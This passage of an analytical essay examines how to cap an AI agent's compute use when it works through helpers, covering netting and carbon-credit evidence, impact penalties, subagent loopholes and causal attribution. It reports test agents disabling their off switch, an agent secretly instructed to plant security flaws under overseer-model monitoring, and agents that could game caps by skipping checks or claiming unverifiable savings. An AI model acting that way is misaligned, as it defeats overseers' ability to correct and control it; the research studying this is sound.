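Now suppose A does the whole archive job while Z waits in reserve. A is in Suzy's position, so it would be assigned either 50 or 100 GPU-hours, depending on a technical choice in the model. If A is assigned 50, Z is assigned 0, and half of the consumption is assigned to no one. With nine backups in reserve, A's share would fall to a tenth, so an agent could still lower its figure by starting more backups.

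Halpern accepts that there may be no single right model, and sees an advantage in the definition shifting the argument to which model best describes the world. That makes it a poor basis for a cap, though it may suit a debate or a trial, because the agent could argue for the model that gives it the lowest figure. An owner who can meter both agents doesn't need any of these tests. A's side used 50 GPU-hours and Z's side used 50, regardless of what either would have done without the other.

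### Small effects on everything

A simple causal count might include every GPU-hour that anyone would have used differently if A hadn't acted. Suppose A's order delays another customer's job by a second. Somebody reads that customer's results at a different moment, and the differences spread. After a few years, hardly any machine is running exactly what it would have run otherwise. The count would be close to the world's whole use of computing, and it would be about the same if A had only sent an email. A cap on this number would rule out every action. A penalty based on it would be equal for every plan, so it wouldn't affect which plan A chose.

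In Naiff and Goel's example, lifting a finger changes the weather, which delays a conception by seconds, so a different person is born. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't think this should count as a high impact, because any small thing could have swung such a close election.

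Their solution is to count only changes that somebody could have predicted. For consumption, this means subtracting the expected total without A's action from the expected total with it. If the breakfast was as likely to lower the world's computing use by a million GPU-hours as to raise it by a million, the expected change is zero, even though the actual change is a million.

This makes the count usable but, like a cut-off at what A could have foreseen, it can reward ignorance. However, an agent with accurate probabilities can't lower its average figure by not checking. Say C normally needs 40 GPU-hours for an index, but one time in ten its software gets stuck in a loop and uses 400. The expected figure is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 400 = 76. If A first runs a free check that shows which it will be, the figure becomes 40 nine times in ten and 400 the other time, so the average is still 76.

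A cap changes this. If the owner limits the order to 100 expected GPU-hours, A can always place the order if it doesn't check, but has to give it up one time in ten if it does. The cap therefore gives A a reason to skip the check in the cases where the owner would most want A to run it.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, and blame depends on what the agent believed. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. They add that courts may judge people by what they should have known, which amounts to judging A by what a competent agent would have expected. The owner still has to decide which checks a competent agent would run, which is easy for a check that uses negligible compute and much harder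 for one that uses 5 GPU-hours.

### Savings that nobody can see

Suppose an agent uses 500 GPU-hours, claims to have saved 450 elsewhere, and reports 50. This is called netting, and it would put the agent within a cap of 50 GPU-hours.

Some ways of cancelling out an effect are harmless. Krakovna's example is an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop and closes it as it leaves. Naiff and Goel also accept this kind of short-term offsetting, but warn that reversing a change made long ago can do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. The worst cases undo the purpose of the task. For example, the agent could put the vase back on the belt, or an AI that cured cancer could kill people to keep the death rate where it was.

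Closing the door reverses the agent's own effect, and anyone can check that the door is shut. The agent can't reverse its use of 500 GPU-hours this way. The claimed 450 is more like a carbon credit, which a company buys to offset its own emissions with somebody else's reduction. The company's emissions stay in the air. The credit is worth something only if the reduction is additional, meaning it would not have happened without the money from selling credits. For example, a landowner who promises not to cut down a forest makes no additional reduction if they never planned to cut it down.

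Additionality is a claim about a baseline, so better measurement can't establish it. *Beyond carbon measurement* makes this point about satellite monitoring of farms, which can provide evidence of what farmers did but can't by itself show that the credits caused it. Similarly, an agent's logs can show that a program used 450 fewer GPU-hours this year than last year, but not that it would have used as much as last year without the agent.

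*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies that tested 2,346 projects against independent baselines. It included only experiments and observational studies with a credible comparison, such as similar land outside a project. The results covered 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued, each standing for one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. An estimated 812 million of these credits did not represent real reductions, leaving about 16% that did.

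| Type of project | Estimated share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF₆, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | 0% |
| Improved forest management in the US | 0% |

The two zeros are probably too low. Probst and colleagues entered zero because the underlying studies found no statistically significant reduction, but a study can miss a real effect. The estimates for single projects are also uncertain. Two research teams evaluated the same 26 deforestation projects, and one estimated that 10.5% of the credits were real, the other 18.5%. Even if the real share were twice the higher estimate, most of those credits would still not be real.

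*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 early projects for preventing deforestation. The evaluations compared each project with similar forest elsewhere, measuring tree loss in both places afterwards. Deforestation was lower in 36 of the projects than in their comparison forests, but the difference was statistically significant for only 12. The projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5), or 4.0 times as much without the nine projects that issued the most credits. Some of the evaluations are also in the review by Probst and colleagues, so the two results aren't independent.

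Most of these projects did some good, but their developers greatly overstated how much. The developers had chosen their own comparison areas and predicted how much forest those areas would lose. The areas they chose were easier to reach and had less forest to begin with. For one project in Peru, the comparison area was on average 13.8 hours' travel from the nearest healthcare, a rough measure of remoteness, while the project was 25.5 hours away. Swinfield and colleagues found that the predictions contributed even more to the overstatement than the choice of areas did. In the project areas, the evaluators' satellite data showed more deforestation than the developers' own data, although some people in the industry had claimed that the evaluators' data missed deforestation.

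Developers and certifiers both had a financial interest in a high baseline. *A framework for unit-level biodiversity credit integrity and market-level governance* calls the result "baseline inflation" and warns that biodiversity credit markets could repeat it. An agent that can stay within its cap by claiming savings also benefits from a high baseline, and it chooses which savings to claim.

These results come from older projects. Kenber and Axelsson (2026), in *The carbon credits debate is finally shifting*, argue that the integrity of credits is noticeably improving. Under newer rules for forests, an independent body calculates the baseline for a whole region, so developers can no longer choose their own comparison areas. Swinfield and colleagues call this a substantial improvement but say it still relies on predictions. They add that deforestation in regions without projects has differed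 from such predictions by as much as 100%. They would issue credits only after measuring what happened in comparable forest.

Netting also magnifies mistakes, because the reported figure is a small difference between two large ones. If the agent has overstated its savings of 450 GPU-hours by 45, the true net figure is 95 instead of 50. The next table applies some of the shares for carbon credits to the agent's claim. Nobody has measured how much agents overstate their savings, so the table only shows how sensitive the net figure is to overstatement.

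| Share of the claimed saving that is real | Real saving | Real net use |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 450 | 50 |
| 68% | 306 | 194 |
| 25% | 112.5 | 387.5 |
| 16% | 72 | 428 |
| 0% | 0 | 500 |

Claiming a larger saving as a safety margin doesn't always help. *Offsetting is more expensive than it's assumed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a donor who wants to be 99% confident of having offset some harm. If there is more than a 1% chance that the chosen charity does more harm than good, giving it more money can't make the donor 99% confident.

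The better rule is to cap gross consumption, which here is the full 500 GPU-hours. An owner can check that figure. If the owner wants to limit what the agent can bring about, it is also the right figure even if every claimed saving is real, because savings elsewhere don't reduce the work the agent has had done.

The objection to a gross cap is that it forbids projects that save more than they use. Suppose A could spend 60 GPU-hours improving the program that rebuilds each archive's index every night, so that each run takes 0.3 GPU-hours instead of 0.5. Across 200 archives, that would save 40 GPU-hours a night. The total saved would exceed the 60 GPU-hours spent by the second night and reach 14,600 GPU-hours in a year, but a gross cap of 50 GPU-hours would stop A before it finished.

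An owner who never reviews the cap will lose some good projects. The owner can reduce this loss by approving a larger budget for a particular project, and the evidence for that decision is easier to get for software than for forests. The owner could first approve 60 GPU-hours for the improvement, then run the new program on 100 archives chosen at random and keep the old one running on the other 100. If the first group uses 30 GPU-hours a night and the second uses 50, the second group's use is the baseline, so nobody has to guess it. The owner could then give A a larger budget for its next improvement, while keeping the 60 GPU-hours for this one on A's account.

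## Impact penalties and the actions of helpers

A cap on GPU-hours doesn't prevent harmful actions that take little work. An impact measure scores what changed, regardless of the resources anyone used to change it, so an owner who used one wouldn't need meters at C and D.

Most proposals subtract the score from the agent's reward. Krakovna and colleagues give the agent, at each step,

*r* − β*d*(*s*; *s*′),

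where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the current state of the world, *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the weight of the penalty. An agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs. The reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty for the eggs, but saving a few seconds by walking through a vase isn't worth the penalty for the vase.

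### Reachable states and attainable goals

A simple choice for *d* is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state. This ignores the size of the damage, since an agent that has broken one vase can't get back, and neither can an agent that has broken a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead, which is the average loss of access to all possible states:

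*d* = average over all states *x* of max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

In the simplest version, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x*, and 0 if it can't. If a room has two vases that the agent can break but not mend, there are four possible states, all reachable while both vases are intact. After the agent breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of the four states, so the score is 2/4 = 0.5. After it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of them, so the score is 3/4 = 0.75.

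In one of their grid worlds, taking the shortest route to the goal means pushing a box into a corner, where it can't be moved again. Agents using the simple measure took that route under every baseline, while agents using relative reachability took a longer one that left the box movable.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, starts from a list of extra goals that need have nothing to do with the task. It penalises an action for changing how well the agent could pursue them:

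Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

Here *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the best score the agent could expect on goal *i* after taking action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The agent then maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*)/Scale(*s*),

where *R* is the reward for the task, λ is the weight, and Scale(*s*) is the sum of the do-nothing scores.

Suppose agent A needs more computing power and can either rent one machine for a night or buy ten. Buying finishes the job sooner and earns a reward of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for renting. The designer has listed three extra goals.

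| | Do nothing | Rent one machine | Buy ten machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on "transcribe a second archive" | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Score on "train a small model" | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Score on "hand back unspent money" | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 5 + 5 + 8 = 18 |
| Penalty divided by the scale of 20 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Reward for the task | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Total with λ = 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

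With λ at 0.5, A rents. With λ below 0.375 it would buy, and with λ above 6 it would do nothing.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. If it penalised only losses, renting would score 0.575 and buying 0.7, so A would buy the ten machines. Turner and colleagues had another reason for including gains. An agent can do nothing once it is switched off, so preventing an imminent shutdown raises its scores on almost every goal. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues with the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled their off switch, while agents penalised for any change did not.

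Comparing one step at a time can make this penalty far too small. Suppose the only extra goal is staying on, and the agent can disable the off switch either now or one step later. With the discount rate that Turner and colleagues used, disabling it now is worth 250, and doing nothing now is worth 249 because the agent can still disable it at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although staying on is worth 250 more than being off. The version of their method that compared single steps failed this test. Comparing forecasts fixes the problem, as it did for A's order to C.

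Neither measure can replace a resource cap. If A uses 100 GPU-hours and ends up able to do exactly what it could do before, its penalty is zero, even though the GPU-hours still used electricity and have to be paid for.

### From SafeLife to adjustable penalties

Surprisingly, the extra goals in the 2019 work could be random. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, probably because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others.

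*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested a single extra goal in SafeLife, a much larger grid world in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agents earned rewards for building or removing certain cells. The side-effect score measured how much the agents disturbed green patterns that did not affect their reward.

| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
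|---|---|---|
| Build patterns while other cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Build patterns, no random cells | higher | 28% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |

The penalty reduced side effects in every task, but by very different amounts. When the team raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

Choosing a penalty's weight is a long-standing problem. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that a weight can be read as the penalty per unit that would enforce some cap. Suppose the *x*th GPU-hour adds 100/*x* to the value of a task. A penalty of 2 per GPU-hour then makes the agent stop at 50 GPU-hours, just as a cap of 50 would. If the task became twice as valuable, the owner would have to double the penalty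 to keep the agent at 50.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight automatically while the agent works. They also replace the extra goals with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be weaker AI models. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for it and that overseer's score for a safe default. After each decision, the weight changes by

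λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α),

where ℓₜ is 1 if the decision turned out badly and 0 if it didn't, α is the share of bad decisions that the owner will accept, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a bad decision raises the weight by 0.285 and a good one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 good decisions to cancel one bad one, which is how the rate settles at one in twenty.

Overman and Bayati prove that after *n* decisions the share of bad ones is at most

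α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/*n*,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the agent always chooses the default. If λ̄ is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the second term after 300 decisions is 11/300, or 3.7 percentage points. The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it needs a default that is always safe.

The method was tested on 300 real software issues. For each issue, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches, using up to 4, 8 and 12 rounds of work. The shortest attempt was the safe default. Half the time, the agent had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the longest attempt. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every patch after seeing four random files from the project.

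| Rule for choosing a patch | Chosen patches with a planted flaw | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the shortest attempt | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the longest attempt | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but the overseers seem to have contributed little. Choosing the longest attempt for a random one in eleven issues, and the shortest for the rest, would also give a flaw rate of 5%. It would solve about 13.5% of issues, less than one percentage point below the overseers' result. Unlike the adjustable penalty, this random rule requires the owner to know the 55% figure in advance.

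The results were better in a text adventure game where players can get ahead by lying or stealing. With a target of 15%, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the average reward was 55.5, compared with 54.0 for an agent without the penalty.

An owner could apply this method to consumption by counting a job as bad if it uses more than 50 GPU-hours. The controller could then hold bad jobs to about one in twenty. It wouldn't limit how far they exceed the threshold, so a bad job could use 60 GPU-hours or 60,000. Overman and Bayati say the method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. The method also requires finding out whether each decision was bad, and for jobs that involve C, that requires the missing meter.

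Penalties can discourage useful help along with harmful help. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested language-model agents that do each other favours outside the intended workflow, sometimes at the expense of a team that isn't present. A penalty on harmful favours cut the harm rate among the test's "trap" favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount.

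### What the agent could do and how the world differs

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both measure what one particular agent could do next. Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical, though "agent-relative" is plainer. A world-relative measure compares the world with the baseline world, regardless of what any agent could do.

The main world-relative proposal is Armstrong and Levinstein's "twenty billion questions". It uses a huge list of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The agent's impact is how much these facts differ with the agent and without it. Naiff and Goel write this as the expected value of the largest difference on the list.

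The list of things an impact penalty measures has to reflect what people care about. In an example from Stuart Armstrong, an AI notices that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone would be trivial in comparison.

The same distinction applies to resource limits. A cap on A's direct consumption is agent-relative, whereas a count of every GPU-hour used because of A is world-relative, since it includes work done on anyone's machine.

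### Armstrong's result

*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Stuart Armstrong, 2020) examines what happens to these measures when an agent has a helper. In its grid world, the penalty depends on how quickly robot A could reach a red button. If A is eight squares away, its score reflects that distance. An independent second robot beside the button doesn't change A's score, because A is no closer.

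A penalty defined in terms of the agent's own abilities doesn't measure what an independent helper does. In the example with the machines, if an independent firm buys the ten machines and A can't use them, A's scores on the three extra goals stay at 4, 4 and 12. Its penalty is therefore zero, even though ten more machines are in use.

If the second robot obeyed A, the score would change, because A could then have the button pressed in a single move. A helper's abilities count towards A's score only to the extent that A controls the helper. The control tests for companies have the same weakness, since they leave out C and D.

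Armstrong's findings depend on what the penalty measures and on the baseline:

| What the penalty measures | Does a helper undermine it? Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| How the world differs (twenty billion questions) | no | yes |
| Losses in the agent's abilities (relative reachability) | no | yes |
| Gains in the agent's abilities (half of attainable utility preservation) | mostly | yes |

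Every entry in the stepwise column is "yes" because the stepwise baseline includes any helper that is already running, as it included C's work. Forecasts can fix this if both they and the baseline assume that A does nothing from now on.

A penalty on losses still works when A has a helper elsewhere, because the helper doesn't restore abilities that A has given up unless A can still call on them. Naiff and Goel note that a powerful enough agent can change a great deal and still keep every state within reach. Relative reachability may therefore limit such an agent less than the table suggests.

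Armstrong reached these results by reasoning about small examples and argued that they hold in general. They show what the definitions leave out, but they don't measure how often a trained agent would end up in such a situation.

Two of his illustrations apply directly to resource limits. In the first, a person carries almost no cash but has a bank card, so the amount of cash is a poor guide to what this person can buy. A limit on the machines or money that A holds has the same flaw if A can draw on an account, a credit line or a firm like C. A better limit would consider what A could obtain on request, which attainable utility is meant to measure.

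The second is a boulder rolling past the red button. To include helpers in the penalty, a designer might ask how quickly each helper could reach the button if it tried. This question makes no sense for a boulder, because its momentum determines its path, but a simple helper's program determines its path just as strictly. Armstrong asks what separates the two, and no formal definition of "subagent" gives a clear answer. The script that rebuilds the archive's index every night is similar because it uses GPU-hours but makes no decisions.

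### The dilemma

Measures of the agent leave out independent helpers, and measures of the world take in everyone's doings.

The 2020 SafeLife experiments included a crude world-relative penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. In two of the tasks where only the agent changed the world, the penalty prevented more side effects than attainable utility preservation did. In the task where other cells appeared at random, the agent wandered about and usually earned no reward.

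A better baseline removes the changes that would have happened anyway, but only if somebody can predict them. Comparing expected totals keeps chaotic effects out of the count, but an owner could not estimate those totals from records. If the world's daily use varies by about a million GPU-hours, the owner would need roughly 800 million days with A and as many without it to detect A's 100 GPU-hours in the daily totals.

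Readers of Armstrong's post disagreed about the remedy. One compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. The answer depends on Carl's age, among other things, so this reader expected a robust measure to need a lot of detail about the environment. Another called responsibility a red herring and pointed out that simple measures already work in complex environments. The second reader may be right about a penalty that only has to make an agent cautious. But the designer of a limit on caused consumption has to address responsibility, because the limit needs a list of whose GPU-hours count.

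### Effects that pass through other agents

The most developed reply measures a change in the world but follows it only through specified agents. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) starts with a clinician and an AI system treating a patient for sepsis. The AI recommends treatments, and the clinician can override them. Suppose the treatment fails, and a different recommendation would probably have saved the patient. That recommendation might have been a better treatment, or it might only have led the clinician to override it. The total counterfactual effect, the difference the other recommendation would have made to the outcome, doesn't distinguish between these two possibilities.

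To separate them, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare three versions of events:

1. The AI makes the other recommendation, and everyone responds naturally.
2. Events happen as they really did.
3. The AI makes its original recommendation and keeps to its real later actions, but the clinician acts as in version 1.

The agent-specific effect through the clinician is the outcome in version 3 minus the outcome in version 2. For consumption, the outcome is GPU-hours used, and the named agents could be B, C and D. The account would then include the consumption A caused through them and leave out the rest of the world.

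*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the total effect of an agent's action into the part that passes through all the agents' later decisions, including its own, and the part that passes through the environment.

We can apply the division to C's part of the archive job. C made two passes over the scans at 20 GPU-hours each, or 40 in total. If A had sent sharper scans, the larger files would have needed 30 GPU-hours a pass, and C, seeing the extra detail, would have chosen to make three passes.

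| Scans | C's decision | Calculation | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | as it really was | 2 × 20 | 40 |
| Sharper | as it would have been with sharper scans | 3 × 30 | 90 |
| Ordinary | as it would have been with sharper scans | 3 × 20 | 60 |
| Sharper | as it really was | 2 × 30 | 60 |

The total effect of sending sharper scans is 90 − 40 = 50 GPU-hours. The part of this effect that comes through C's decision is 60 − 40 = 20 GPU-hours.

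It is tempting to calculate the environment's part from the last row, as 60 − 40 = 20. But the two parts would then add up to 40 instead of 50, because the third pass would also have used the larger files. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this by working backwards. They keep C's new decision and ask what would change if the scans went back to normal. The answer is 60 − 90 = −30, and they subtract it:

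total effect = effect through decisions − reverse effect through the environment

50 = 20 − (−30).

They prove that the parts always add up to the total. In one simulated sepsis case, a different decision by the clinician would have given the treatment an 82% chance of success. Of those 82 percentage points, 37.4 (45.6%) passed through later decisions by the clinician and the AI, and 44.6 (54.4%) through the patient's condition.

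This makes the boulder problem less serious. The total includes the nightly script's consumption whether the script is classed as an agent or as part of the environment, so nobody has to settle which it is. The problem returns when an owner counts only the effect through named agents, because somebody then has to decide whether to name the script.

The experiments suggest that effects through others are often large. In the first sepsis study, the team examined 9,197 alternative actions that would very probably have saved a simulated patient. When the clinician's trust in the AI was set at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly 40% of the AI's alternative actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician alone. This effect fell to zero as trust rose to 1, which is correct because the clinician then never overrides the AI. An older method still gave a positive figure.

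The second study calculated the effects of 8,728 alternative actions through the clinician and through the AI separately. The sum of these two effects differed from the joint effect by up to 95%, while the Shapley shares added up to it. In another test, a language model planned deliveries for two robots, and the team looked at what would have happened if one robot had picked up a different object. The planner would have changed its instructions, but its share of the effect was zero because it couldn't move anything itself.

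That zero would be a strange result for a resource account, because A is the agent that the owner wants to limit, even though it only plans the work and places the orders. The division is more useful for explaining a total than for deciding how much of it to charge. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that somebody who couldn't have predicted how others would respond might deserve less blame. In their sepsis case, the clinician would receive 73.5% of the blame. If A's account left out the 20 GPU-hours that depended on C's decision, it would show an increase of 30 instead of 50, and a cap on that account would omit the same kind of consumption that a direct cap omits.

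### A model of how the others respond

All of this requires a causal model of how the other agents would respond to things that never happened, which ordinary records can't supply. Suppose C's logs show that it makes a third pass on half of its jobs with ordinary scans and half of those with sharper ones. The same jobs might get a third pass either way, or sharper scans might reverse the decision every time, so that jobs that would have had three passes get two, and vice versa. Both models fit the logs perfectly, but they imply different effects of A's choice of scans on any particular job. A randomised trial wouldn't settle which model is right, because it would give the same percentages under both.

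Triantafyllou and colleagues get a unique answer by assuming noise monotonicity, which means that the possible outcomes have an order and that luck which pushes towards a higher outcome in one situation never pushes towards a lower one in another. This rules out the reversing model. The assumption is plausible for C, but nobody can check it from the logs, and Triantafyllou and colleagues accept that such assumptions often fail in practice.

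In tests with six simulated agents moving through a network, the estimates were still fairly good despite errors of up to five percentage points in how often each agent was assumed to act at random. Assuming the wrong order of outcomes could make the estimates much worse, although in the sepsis simulation the main patterns held under several different orders.

An owner of AI agents can also gather evidence by running them again. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems with several language-model agents, treats agent-specific effects as a theoretical foundation for tracing those systems' failures. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a practical version, which changes one step of a run and repeats everything after it many times. The methods that Liu and Li review score each rerun by whether the agents reach their goal, but an owner could record GPU-hours instead.

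Reruns can mislead because they also redraw the outcome of every later chance event. Suppose C's indexing software got stuck in its one-in-ten loop and used 400 GPU-hours. Rerunning the job from any earlier step would use 76 GPU-hours on average, so changing the greeting in A's first message would seem to save 324. *Causal Agent Replay* deals with this by looking for the latest step at which a change still makes a clear difference, which here would be in C's software.

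The owner also has to decide what replaces the step or agent they remove. *Agents that Matter* (2026) makes this choice part of the question, because deleting an agent and swapping it for a weaker one can lead to different shares.

Reruns can also take a lot of compute. Triantafyllou and colleagues used 100 samples for each estimate, which takes little compute in a simulator, but repeating B's transcription 100 times would use 3,000 GPU-hours, sixty times the cap on the whole job. The owner can rerun only A and B, whose consumption the owner's meter already records. C has no reason to repeat its work for an order that A never placed, and D doesn't know that A exists.

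## Double counting and the division of responsibility

The archive job puts 100 GPU-hours on A's account if A answers for its whole chain. But C is a business that may have a cap of its own, and so may B and D. Suppose each of the four reports its own use plus everything its subagents and suppliers used:

| Party | Own use | Used by its helpers and suppliers | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 90 | 100 |
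| B | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| D | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Sum | 100 | 110 | 210 |

The machines ran for 100 GPU-hours, but the reports add up to 210. This is double counting, which means entering the same unit of consumption in more than one actor's account. D's 20 GPU-hours appear three times, in the accounts of D, C and A. B's 30 and C's 40 each appear twice, and A's 10 appear once.

All four reports are correct, but they lack additivity, meaning they don't sum to the real total, so nobody should add them up. A could easily make this mistake in its own account. If it asked every helper for a full report and added the answers to its own 10, it would get 10 + 30 + 60 + 20 = 120, which counts D's 20 twice because C's 60 already includes it. A has to ask either every helper for only its own use, or only B and C, the two it deals with directly, for full reports.

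### Why longer chains inflate the sum

The excess from double counting depends on how many firms share the work. *On the Promise and Pitfalls of Optimizing Embodied Carbon* (Bashir, Irwin and Shenoy, 2023) describes a chain of five firms that leads from a mine to an online service. Each firm reports its own emissions plus its embodied carbon, which is the carbon emitted in making what it buys. Four of the firms emit 100 kg each, and the reported figures are consistent with the fifth emitting nothing itself. The real total would then be 400 kg, but the firms report 100, 200, 300, 400 and 400 kg, which add up to 1,400 kg.

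If eight firms do the work of the first four and emit 50 kg each, the real total is still 400 kg, but the nine reports add up to 2,200 kg.

In general, if *n* firms in a line each emit an equal share of a total *E*, the first reports *E*/*n*, the second 2*E*/*n*, and so on up to *E*. These reports add up to *E*(*n* + 1)/2, which is 5.5 times the real total for ten firms and 50.5 times for a hundred.

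Savings multiply in the same way. If the mine in the first chain cuts its emissions by 50 kg, all five firms can report a cut of 50 kg, or 250 kg altogether. The accounts look much the same whether the mine switched to renewable energy or the cloud company found a way to buy fewer servers. Bashir and colleagues would credit the mine in the first case, but in the second, the cloud company should probably get the credit for the lower emissions further up the chain.

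### Blame and accountability

Gillenwater traces the overlap to two meanings of "responsibility". If ten people throw rocks at a window at the same time and it breaks, and ten others knowingly gathered the rocks for them, all twenty are to blame. Blaming one of them doesn't reduce the blame on the others.

Accountability is exclusive. For example, a project manager gives each task to one employee, who answers for it even if colleagues help. If everyone answered for every task, assigning tasks would serve little purpose.

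Scope 3 follows the logic of blame, since any company with some influence on an emission may have to report it. Gillenwater wants inventories to follow the logic of accountability instead. A rule would assign each indirect emission to one company in a defined group, in proportion to physical flows of material or energy, without claiming that the company caused it. Gillenwater calls it "ludicrous" to divide a tonne by causation, with 5% for one company and 10% for another, unless accountants first establish a new field for measuring causes. The degree of responsibility can change with the choice of causal model, which gives some support to that view.

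Defenders of Scope 3 see the overlap as useful. Manufacturing Digital's *Carbon Measures Tackles Carbon Accounting Double-Counting* reports that the GHG Protocol's designers count it among the framework's "greatest strengths", because it encourages companies to manage emissions comprehensively. In the archive job, D could cut its 20 GPU-hours by improving its software, C could cut them by choosing another supplier, and A could cut them by ordering a simpler index. If any of them left those hours out of its account, the account would hide its opportunity to cut them.

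A whole-chain account also passes the outsourcing-neutrality test, because A's total is 100 whether A does the work or delegates it.

Gillenwater objects that accountability weakens as more companies share it. This is plausible for voluntary reports, where each company can wait for the others to act, but less convincing for an enforced cap. If A has to stop at 50, it doesn't get to use more just because D's GPU-hours are also counted on someone else's account.

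Exclusive accountability doesn't require a split, either. An owner could make A alone answerable for all 100 GPU-hours, just as a manager might make one employee answerable for a whole project. The total would be correct, but B, C and D would each be charged with zero.

### Passing the charge along with the product

The simplest additive rule attributes consumption only to the direct user. The figures are then 10, 30, 40 and 20, which add up to 100, but A can lower its figure by delegating work.

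*Accounting for Climate Change* (Kaplan and Ramanna, 2021) proposed a more ambitious rule called E-liability, which treats emissions much as a factory treats costs. As Kaplan (2024) explains in a lecture, a company takes over the emissions in the products it buys from its direct suppliers, adds its own direct emissions, and assigns the total to its products. When it sells a product, the buyer takes over that product's share. In the original example, retold in *AI-driven E-Liability Knowledge Graphs* (Oladeji, Mousavi and Roston, 2023), the liability starts at a mine and moves through a shipping company, a steel company and a maker of car doors until it reaches the person who buys the car.

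The same method works for GPU-hours:

| Balance after each event | A | B | C | D | A's owner | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone finishes work | 10 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| D delivers to C | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B and C deliver to A | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| A delivers the archive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The balances always add up to 100, but A's balance drops to zero once it delivers the archive, so a cap on the final balance would never stop anything. The cap has to apply to the total ever entered in A's ledger, which is 100 GPU-hours.

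The entries for the four parties are 100, 30, 60 and 20, the same figures that added up to 210. One ledger can therefore supply both kinds of number, since the balances show who holds each unit now and the entries show each party how much its whole chain has used.

The method needs a rule for dividing shared work. Kaplan compares this with activity-based costing, which spreads shared expenses over products according to the activities each one needs. Suppose C spent 30 GPU-hours testing its index software before using it for three customers, including A. An equal split would add 10 GPU-hours to A's account. But C might prefer to assign more of the test to customers who have no cap, and A's owner couldn't easily check whether it had.

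Mistakes also pass down the chain. In the five-firm example, if each of the four emitting firms understates its emissions by 10 kg, the last firm inherits 360 kg instead of 400. It can't detect the missing 40 kg from its own records.

Large companies now back a version of this method. Bloomberg's *BlackRock’s GIP Joins Exxon in Backing New CO2 Accounting Model* (2025) reports that Carbon Measures, a coalition that includes Exxon Mobil, BASF and Banco Santander, wants a framework without double counting. According to Inside Energy & Environment's *Carbon Measures Coalition Signals Growing Momentum for Ledger-Based Carbon Accounting* (2025), the coalition planned to start developing guidelines in 2026.

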